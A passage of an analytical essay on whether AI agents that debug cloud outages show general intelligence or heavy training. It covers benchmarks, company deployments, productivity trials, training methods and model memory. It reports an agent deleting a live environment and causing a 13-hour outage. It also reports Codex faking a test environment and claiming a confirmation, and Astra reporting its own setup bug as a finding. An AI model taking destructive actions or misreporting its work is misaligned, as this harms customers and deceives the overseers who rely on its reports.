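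The shop needs an engineer who can fix more than half of its outages, so the horizon at 80% success matters more to it than the horizon at 50%, and it is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first published estimates, in February 2026, were 14 and a half hours for 50% and about one hour for 80%.

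GPT-5's two figures give a k of about 0.8. The same curve predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Extended to 99% success, it would give a horizon of about half a minute, though that number shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR (2026) also cautions that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon.

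The gap may be wider in ordinary work. Faisal also summarises an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam of internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On employees' real tasks, Naam put the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the difference may come from vague requests and missing context rather than lack of skill, but the shop's engineer would have to deal with those too.

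The time horizons themselves are uncertain, because there are few very long tasks and people's times on them are often guesses. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

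One doubling of the time horizon can also require more improvement than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with task length below and above that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes recent growth more impressive than early growth.

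The people in these comparisons are skilled but new to the task. METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. An engineer who maintains the shop's order service might need ten minutes for a fix that takes a newcomer an hour. So the horizons support A1 fairly well if "skilled people" means capable newcomers with a clear assignment, but less well if it means the shop's own engineers.

### How test beds break a cloud system on purpose

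A program can test a fix to code, but repairing a cloud service means changing a system while it runs, so researchers have had to build working imitations of online services, with simulated customers. They then inject a fault by deleting a setting, stopping a process, or making some disk reads fail. The agent gets logs, performance measurements and a command line, and has to find out what went wrong.

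The early benchmarks differed in their tasks. OpenRCA provides recordings from past failures, so an agent can trace the root cause but has nothing to repair. AIOpsLab runs a live system and scores agents separately on detecting, locating, explaining and fixing each failure. ITBench, from IBM researchers and their colleagues, also uses live systems. Models did badly at first. In the original papers, from early 2025, the best agent solved about 11% of OpenRCA's cases, and agents resolved about 14% of ITBench's outage scenarios.

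Clark and colleagues have the agent diagnose and repair each failure in one continuous job, and they grade the two parts separately. The agent submits its diagnosis in ordinary language, and a language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the trouble started rather than one that suffered the effects. It needs at least seven out of nine to pass. On a sample of 100, this grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. When the agent says the repair is finished, a program checks whether the fault is gone from the live system and customers' requests succeed again.

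The best performer was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It diagnosed 72.6% of failures, repaired 75.6%, and did both in 60.7% of runs. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 did both in 53.3%. When Clark and colleagues added harmless glitches unrelated to the fault, these combined scores fell to 53.7% and 45.9%. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the true cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the glitch they were investigating.

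The diagnosis and repair grades disagree surprisingly often. Claude Code's repair worked 84% of the time when its diagnosis was correct, and still worked 54% of the time when the diagnosis was wrong. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried another theory, which is good practice. At other times it matched a symptom to a standard remedy without understanding the cause. For example, if the shop's service fetched its password at every start, an agent that restarted it without knowing why it had failed would get orders working again. In ITBench, a loop that simply restarts components could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems, because restarting cleared the alert without fixing the defect.

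Agents did much worse on kinds of failure that earlier test beds lacked. Claude Code's combined score fell from 60.8% on problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench to 28.2% on the new kinds, and Codex's fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. In one new problem, a disk intermittently failed to read data. All the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed examining the disk. In another group of problems, a brief burst of load made requests time out, and the service's repeated retries kept it overloaded long after the burst had passed. Agents found either the aggressive retry setting or the shortage of capacity, but never both.

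There were only 13 new problems, with three runs each. Claude Code's combined score on them rose to 48.7% when the distracting glitches were present, which I can only explain as noise from the small sample. The drop is large for every capable agent, so I still believe its direction, but not its exact size.

These results also predate Astra by several months, and Astra's jump on Terminal-Bench suggests that newer agents would do better. Clark and colleagues compared agents with each other rather than with engineers, so the cloud repair tests supporting A1 show rapid progress from a low start but not how agents compare with humans.

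### What happens in working companies?

The largest set of published figures from live operations comes from OpenAI, describing its own product. Its "Performance Factory" sends Codex agents to investigate whenever ChatGPT becomes slower or less available. In just over three months, the agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations and found a root cause in more than 600. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) adds counts that VentureBeat obtained from OpenAI's performance team. About 400 cases led to a proposed fix. Engineers eventually deployed around 50 fixes that matched or drew on an agent's suggestion, and around 15 were exactly what the agent had written.

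Some alerts presumably had no cause worth finding, and engineers may have had more important work than finishing a small improvement, so 15 in 1,700 is too harsh a measure of the agents' success rate. Still, the figures suggest that the agents are more useful for diagnosis than for finished repairs. OpenAI's own account has a section titled "Fixing the regression is the hard part". Engineers still approve every change, according to *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026).

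OpenAI also says that a fast mode of Codex has become its engineers' default for investigating incidents and has cut the work from hours to minutes. This is a success story selected by the company that sells the tool, but it is plausible because an agent can follow several leads at once while an engineer follows one.

Agents have caused outages as well as repaired them. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system two months earlier. The agent decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a person who had given the agent too much access, rather than the AI. An engineer with the same access might have made the same mistake, but few would choose to delete a live system to repair it, so the agent's judgment may also have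 been at fault.

A less visible kind of failure may be more common. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes asking Codex, in mid-2025, to find which change had introduced a bug. Codex named several changes that could not be right, then a plausible one, and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when Luu repeated the steps by hand, the demonstration turned out to be fake. Codex had built an artificial environment that would produce the expected failure. In the shop, the equivalent would be a test order that succeeds only because it never reaches the real database.

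Luu went on to use agents much more. One of Luu's systems now proposes fixes for customer complaints, and a person reviews them. So far it has had no known false positives, meaning fixes for bugs that didn't exist. Luu also found that having independent agents recheck each alleged bug substantially reduces false alarms. Much of such a system's reliability comes from the checks around the model, so the same model may be much more dependable at one company than at another.

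### Does the engineer save any time?

An agent can solve a task without saving anyone time. Suppose the shop's engineer could fix the password problem alone in 30 minutes. With an agent, the engineer's expected time is roughly

time to ask + time to check + (1 − p) × 30 minutes

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds. If p is 0.8 and asking and checking take 5 minutes together, the engineer spends 11 minutes on average and saves 19. If they take 25 minutes, because the engineer has to reread every log to be sure, the average is 31 and the agent is a slight hindrance. METR (2026) makes the same point about its own measure: nobody can turn a time horizon into a speed-up without data on how long people spend on prompting, waiting and checking.

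METR tested the question directly in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

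The developers' misjudgment of their own speed may be the most lasting result, because better models don't make people better at judging how fast they work. This holds even though the models in the trial are long out of date and people who already know a project thoroughly have the least to gain from an assistant. Many confident reports about coding agents rest on the same kind of impression.

By contrast, in the follow-up that METR (2026) published in February, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. Such trials had become difficult to run by then because, as Rosa Del Mar (2026) notes, developers are less willing to let chance decide whether they may use AI. Some held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial understated the benefit.

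A newer design avoids the problem by giving everybody AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight working hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study shows that newer models help people more on this kind of task, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI.

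### Can the engineer go back to sleep?

Letting an agent work unsupervised saves the time spent checking its repairs, but it also removes the person who would catch a bad one. Rare failures then matter more than average performance. An agent that fixes 95 out of 100 outages in ten minutes each, but deletes the customer records in one of the other five, is worse than a slow engineer who never deletes them.

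Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring whether models can safely repair cloud systems without supervision. They usually score a harmless failure and a disastrous one alike as zero, and they use disposable systems. Results from real work are more informative, and so far they suggest that models should be supervised. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two strongest of November 2026, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees. Those tasks involve research and analysis, so they are only indirect evidence of how models would handle outages.

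For the password problem, the shop could let the agent act alone within limits. Restarting the order service is easy to undo, and sending a test order through the real database is a check that is hard to get wrong. The agent could do both at 2 a.m. and leave a record for the morning. If the fix seemed to require deleting data or changing accounts that other programs use, the agent would have to wake the engineer.

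## Does skill at debugging show general intelligence, or training on debugging?

Even if the first colleague is right that models repair faults about as well as skilled newcomers, the argument still has to establish what explains the repairs. The explanation in premise A2 is a general ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, while the explanation in B5 is heavy practice on debugging. Most repairs fit either explanation.

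### The case from usefulness

Debugging is hard to reduce to a list of remedies because the same error page can result from a full disk, an expired certificate or a wrong password. An agent has to guess at a cause, work out what else would be true if the guess were right, check, and drop the guess if the evidence goes against it. In the shop case, the right second command depended on the output of the first.

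Developers also haven't built a practice task for every possible combination of faults. A system with 50 components that can each fail in ten ways has 500 single faults, but more than 120,000 combinations of two faults in different components. A model that can handle combinations it never practised must be applying something it learned from those it did. This is a good argument that models generalize to some extent, but it doesn't show how much, because most outages probably come from common single faults, and a model can often deal with a pair by fixing one fault and then the other.

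In a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument that doesn't depend on debugging. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across many fields and depth within them, but not perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either.

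Chen and colleagues judge machines as we judge each other. When we judge whether other people understand something, we "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence builds up. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in one Turing test the judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The middle level is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which we don't demand of people. Chen and colleagues thought that models had already reached the first two levels, and OpenAI's mathematical results this autumn are at least a start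 on the third.

This is a better argument than the one from the shop, because training on outages does not by itself explain the model's performance on chemistry and olympiad problems. But developers trained the model on those too, so training may explain all of these skills.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a version of this point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, a large enough look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed question, but nobody would call the table intelligent. So good answers alone don't prove intelligence. We infer intelligence because it best explains the answers, so it matters how a system came to produce them. Maudlin compares this to recognizing fruit. A glance is enough in an ordinary grocery, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations.

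Maudlin's table shows that behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of intelligence. It doesn't show that language models work like tables, and no table could contain an entry for the shop's own configuration before the shop existed. We still need to ask what the model was trained on, because we can be fairly sure that a human engineer who fixes an odd fault hasn't rehearsed many thousands of outages, but we can't assume that about a model.

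Some other objections concern terminology. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two meant the same. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, pointed out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. Neither objection affects the claim that models perform well across many mental tasks, but both make it harder to infer A3 from that claim.

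### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, whose idea that developers can "buy" skill with enough data lies behind ARC Prize's definition, gave the idea a formal shape in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Stripped down, the measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system had before it started learning the task. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. The difficulty of generalizing is the share of the test solution, from 0 to 1, that cannot be obtained from the shortest solution to the practice cases. The full version also weights each task by its value and each possible course of training by its probability.

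Suppose the model has practised on services that kept using an old database password, and the procedure it learned there works unchanged in the shop. The difficulty of generalizing is then zero, so the repair shows no intelligence on this measure, however fast and tidy it was. An engineer who has only ever dealt with web pages and works out the same fault from the logs shows a good deal of intelligence, even if the repair takes all night.

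Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do the job, and there is no general method for finding those lengths. Nobody can therefore use the formula to calculate a score for GPT-6 Astra. It does identify what to find out before drawing conclusions from a repair, above all how much the test differed from the training. The formula also doesn't imply that models are unintelligent, since a heavily trained model could still score well on tasks that its training barely covers.

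### How a model practises

Here is how one round of practice in post-training might go for a fault like the shop's.

1. A developer sets up a small web service on an isolated computer, breaks its database login, and writes a program that places a test order.
2. The model attempts the repair 16 times from the same starting point. It picks each word partly by chance, so the attempts differ.
3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the order goes through and 0 if it doesn't.
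4. The training program compares each attempt with the others. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
5. The training program shifts the weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more probable and those made in failed attempts less so. Then it moves on to another task.

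In step 5, every choice in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including pointless ones. Over many tasks, the credit for pointless choices tends to cancel out because they also appear in failed attempts.

The model can learn from rewards without being shown how to diagnose anything. It might pick up a narrow habit, such as restarting the service whenever a certain message appears, or a broad one, such as reading the logs before changing anything. Either would raise its rewards. B5 requires the habits to be mostly narrow, which doesn't follow from the fact that the model practiced.

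If all 16 attempts fail, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, a group of 16 contains a success only about 1.6% of the time, while a thousand attempts would contain at least one 63% of the time. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, says this is why companies also buy so many worked examples from human experts, which raise the chance of a first success. Patel describes the whole process as manufacturing data, because the company uses computing power to find attempts that pass the check, then trains the model to predict them. He puts the number of attempts at hundreds to thousands per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

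Code suits this method unusually well. Tests can check a fix quickly and with little effort, and a developer can copy the same broken service onto thousands of machines. Developers can also create practice faults easily by damaging working software, and the original version shows that a solution exists. Grading a legal opinion or a magazine cover, by contrast, takes someone with taste or training. The same features make coding skill easy to demonstrate. This complicates the first colleague's argument, because coding has the most striking demonstrations and is also the field where practice is most likely to explain them.

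### What companies spend, and what that suggests

Patel estimates that the industry supplying expert examples and practice environments earns billions of dollars a year, and expects it to earn tens of billions soon. Two of its firms, Mercor and Surge, have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and create templates for market research. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts. He gives no source for the totals and doesn't say what share goes to debugging, so they are weaker evidence for B5 than for the size of the industry.

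Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, describes the same work from the developer's side in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Training on the public web gave models wide knowledge, and Ng considers them more general than earlier software that only predicted house prices or played Go. After developers had used most of the open web, progress became piecemeal. To improve a model's skill in a particular programming language or medical niche, researchers find or generate data for that field, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng thinks a typical person generalizes to a much wider range of tasks after far less reading and practice. But Ng also says that models generalize to a limited degree, and expects this ability and the piecemeal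 work to keep progress rapid.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that the companies' spending on building skills into models beforehand suggests they expect the models to go on generalizing poorly. He reasoned that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day use, and that if models won't learn this way soon, AGI is not close. By AGI he meant a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge work.

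He considered the obvious reply that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers and command lines, but thought people underestimated how much of a job depends on things specific to one company. In the shop, those things include which other programs log in with the same password.

The reply deserves more weight than Patel gave it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel himself points out that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even absurdly inefficient training pays off. A company would therefore train its model in common skills whether the model learned slowly or quickly, much as an airline trains pilots on a simulator even though they could learn a good deal on the job. The spending shows that the training is worth the money, but it is weak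 evidence about what a model could do without it.

In the same essay he also argues that data must be driving progress because open models trail closed ones by only about four months, by Epoch AI's estimate. He says competitors can copy data by questioning a public model, but can't copy training tricks that way. This argument is even weaker, because training tricks can spread through staff changing jobs, rumours and reverse engineering, and in December he had suggested that these might keep the companies level.

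### Which repairs would tell the two explanations apart?

Probability gives a simple way to weigh a repair as evidence. Call the two hypotheses "general", meaning that the model can reason its way through unfamiliar faults, and "practice", meaning that it succeeds only where a fault resembles its training. Bayes' rule says

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if "general" ÷ chance of the result if "practice")

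Every number in this table is invented. It starts from even odds.

| Result | Chance if "general" | Chance if "practice" | Ratio | Belief in "general" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a common fault | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fixes a fault in an unfamiliar private system | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
| Fails to fix the fault in the unfamiliar system | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 30% |

Seeing the model make the common repair changes belief by about one percentage point, because the general intelligence and debugging training hypotheses both predicted it. Seeing it make the unfamiliar repair changes belief much more, although the model is less likely to manage that repair under either hypothesis.

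Many common repairs add up to strong evidence of general intelligence only if a general model fixes common faults more often than a well-practised one. On these numbers, forty in a row would multiply the odds by nearly nine and bring belief in "general" to 90%, but almost all of that increase comes from the guess that practice alone fixes 90% of common faults rather than 95%. If a well-practised model fixes 95% of them, as a general model does, the ratio is exactly 1 and forty repairs don't change the odds. A programmer who has watched a model fix forty common bugs has good evidence that it is reliable on that sort of bug, but perhaps almost no evidence about whether the reliability comes from general intelligence or from practice.

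It is hard to find a system that is unfamiliar to a model. A company's secret code may still use the same databases and web frameworks as everyone else's, so a model can treat it as a familiar system with strange names. A system that really is unlike others may simply be harder to debug, for people as well. The nearest published case is Claude Code's 28% success on the cloud-repair test's new kinds of failure, well below the invented 60% and well above the invented 5%. The test did not include a group of engineers who were also new to those failures, which would have helped to show whether Claude Code failed because the problems were unfamiliar or because they were hard.

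### Does training in one field help in another?

If practice on code builds a general ability, rather than only skill at code, it should also improve performance on tasks unrelated to code. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch with and without code in their pretraining text. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, while performance on code improved twelvefold. Some benefit carried over to other tasks, but it was much smaller than the gain on code, and the models were tiny by current standards.

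In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains into other fields. For a cleaner comparison, they then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by different methods. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method described above, generalized well to other fields, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities.

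This result complicates both colleagues' positions. Skill in one checkable field often doesn't transfer to others, so A2 needs evidence that debugging skill does. But practice with rewards transferred better than the other method, so a model that developers trained heavily on debugging can also have some general ability.

### Do scores rise and fall together?

Psychologists have faced a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single factor, *g*, for general intelligence. In a typical set of tests, one factor accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same analysis to language models, using benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, though most combinations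 of model and benchmark had no score.

Every pair of benchmarks with enough data was positively correlated, at 0.82 on average. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks (general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, science and short coding problems), one factor explained 90% of the variation. Part of that is simply because later models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, one factor still explained 77% of the variation, more than it does in people.

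The "fall" in his title is less certain. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer interprets this drop as companies starting to specialize. For models released after September 2024, he reports 64% on a smaller set of benchmarks and a possible second factor, but he acknowledges that there were only four such models, too few to test the idea.

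Krakauer also reports that skills seem to trade off once the common factor is removed: models that do better than expected on hard science questions do worse on routine arithmetic and code. Much of this pattern results from how the remaining scores are calculated. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one test has to be offset by low scores on others. With five tests, the average correlation between the remaining scores should be around −1/4 even if no real trade-off exists, and his average is −0.24.

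The common factor does not show that the first colleague is right, because a company with more money, computing power and experts can pay for practice in every field at once, and its model's scores will then rise together whether or not skill in one field helps in another. Krakauer mentions shared training text and training aimed at known benchmarks as possible causes of the common factor. Ilić and Gignac also found a strong common factor in an earlier analysis of 591 models, but they preferred to call it general "achievement" rather than intelligence.

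Coding seems only loosely related to the common factor. In a set of six benchmarks that included harder general knowledge, the coding test contributed less than half as much to the factor as the knowledge tests did, though only nine models had complete scores. Newer models show a milder version of this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index at the time, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software index. These gaps between two very strong models are small, but they suggest that the best model at coding need not be the best at everything else.

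### What happens on work nobody built a benchmark for?

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work offer some evidence. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that graders used the same checklists they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

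Astra missed a fairly simple bug in its own pilot experiment, where no failing test or error alert pointed to one. It set the text limit for the models it was testing too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. An engineer would recognize this as a fault in the setup, but Astra reported it as an important finding about what the models could do.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after it was given many samples of Epoch's house style. B5 predicts this difference, because programs can check the answers to clearly defined tasks, so developers can train models on them. The same difference would also appear if judgement were just harder.

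Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a 17-point gap on real work is a reason not to infer general ability from benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

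The models' failure to meet Epoch's staff standard sounds worse than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It had already dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Meeting 82% of a research group's private checklist is also hard to explain by narrow practice alone. Developers have surely trained their models to write reports and analyse data, but probably not to Epoch's standards or on Epoch's projects.

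Agents score lower on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web design. An agent succeeds if human judges find its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at the index's release, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A software engineer would probably fail most of these projects too, and we wouldn't conclude that the engineer lacked general intelligence. But the engineer could learn to do some of them in six months, and a success rate on first attempts doesn't measure that ability to learn.

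These results fit neither A2 nor B5 as the colleagues put them. Practice very probably can replace general reasoning for common faults, contrary to A2. Training on mathematics has also improved models' work in other fields, which counts against the claim in B5 that models do well *only* because of practice. Debugging skill seems to come from heavy training that carries over well to similar problems, but less well as problems become stranger or harder to check. Researchers have not yet measured well how quickly the skill declines as problems differ more from those in training.

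### Engineers train for years too

The first colleague can fairly object that if specific training disqualifies the model from counting as generally intelligent, it seems to disqualify the shop's engineer on duty too. She may have spent four years on a degree and ten more repairing servers, and much of what looks like reasoning at 2 a.m. is her memory of earlier faults.

The usual answer concerns the quantity of training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words or word fragments. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold. By his figures, it is enormous even at ten trillion, about 50,000-fold, but reaches a millionfold only at 200 trillion.

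Evolution might have given humans the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution may have supplied a good learning method, but the genome is too small to store what a person learns in a lifetime. Children also take in perhaps the equivalent of tens or hundreds of billions of words through their eyes and hands, but people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are no less intelligent.

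A third possibility is that models are inefficient because they are still smaller than brains. Patel tests this with a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to the results of pretraining in 2022:

average penalty = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the penalty that no model can avoid. The fitted exponents were about 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total penalty. It would therefore need about 8.5 times less text. This is far short of a factor of 50,000, so if the formula holds that far, making today's kind of model bigger will not close the gap.

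The colleagues need to compare how much more training the engineer and the model each require for the next skill, rather than over a whole lifetime, because both already have a general education when they arrive at the shop. Patel thinks the model still requires more than a person, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. His evidence is how much data companies *use*, which sets only an upper limit on what a model needs. That limit may be far too high, because a company selling to millions of customers has every reason to keep training long after the model is competent. To find out what a model needs, someone would have to vary the number of practice tasks and see how few are enough.

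Chen and colleagues deny that efficiency matters. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who got there in a year. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that an infant and a language model are too different for that comparison. She suggests that the infant recognizes patterns, while the model relies on sheer volume.

Chen and colleagues are right about chess. But if both masters now took up Go, most people would expect the one who needed a year to master chess to be the stronger Go player by Christmas. The shop has to make a similar prediction when it replaces its payment system with one that its own staff have written. An engineer and a model that were equally good at fixing the old system may not be equally good at fixing the new one, and the shop can't tell from the record of old repairs which to call.

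## In what sense does a released model not learn?

According to premise B1, a released model learns nothing lasting from its work. Suppose that a week after the shop's outage, a contractor leaves, the administrator changes the database password early, and orders start failing again. How much the model can use from the earlier outage depends on what records the shop kept.

| What the shop kept | What the model has when the fault returns | Likely effect |
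|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Its training and the new alert | It investigates from scratch and again needs about ten minutes |
| The earlier conversation | The full text of last week's repair, if it fits in the context window | It checks the password first |
| Written notes | A few lines about the repair | It is quick if the notes cover the point, and may go astray if they are wrong |
| A searchable record | Whatever past text a search returns | It can recover a detail that no note mentions, if it searches for the right thing |
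| Updated weights | A changed tendency, but no text about last week | It may suspect the password without a reminder, but may have become worse at something else |

The weights have changed since last week only in the bottom row, so B1 is true of the weights in the other four rows. But the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts adaptation after release as continual learning if it persists and affects later behaviour, whether the system stores it in the weights or elsewhere. By that standard, B1 is false of a system that keeps useful notes. That doesn't settle whether such notes are enough for AGI.

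### How text in the window changes the model's behaviour

If the harness puts last week's repair into the context window, the model can use it through attention, the part of the network that lets each new word depend on earlier ones. For each new word, the network gives every earlier word a score, s, for how relevant it is at that point, and converts the scores into shares:

share of word i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all the earlier words

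It then mixes information from the earlier words in those proportions. If three words score 4, 1 and 0, the first gets about 94% of the total weight. A real network does this many times, in many layers.

When last week's log is in the context, attention can pick out where the same error appeared and make the model more likely to repeat the step that followed. The weights determine the attention scores but don't change, so the model retains nothing from the log once the harness removes it.

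*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. The comparison suits a model with a bare harness, but a model with notes is more like a patient who keeps a good diary.

### When the history is too long for the window

The simplest way to handle a long history is to drop the oldest text. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, did this once the history passed 175,000 characters, and discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game from scratch at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old text, the model's score on the public games rose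 from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gives only the combined effect of the two changes, so we can't tell how much compaction contributed.

In compaction, a model summarizes the history so far, and the summary replaces that history in the context window. The shop's long repair log might become "Orders failed after a password change. Updated the password and restarted the service." This summary omits that the invoicing program uses the same account, which the model may need to know next time. If each round of compaction keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, five rounds keep only 59%.

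OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it launched GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly squeezing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. It is meant for long sessions, so the harness would also have to keep the notes and the record of earlier windows after the session ended for them to help the shop a week later.

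The harness can give the model a note every time, but the note contains only what someone decided in advance to write down. It can also go out of date. If the shop moves its passwords to a new location on Wednesday, last week's note will send the model to the old one. A search can find anything in the record, but only if the model runs one and its query is close enough to what the record contains.

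### How fine-tuning changes the weights

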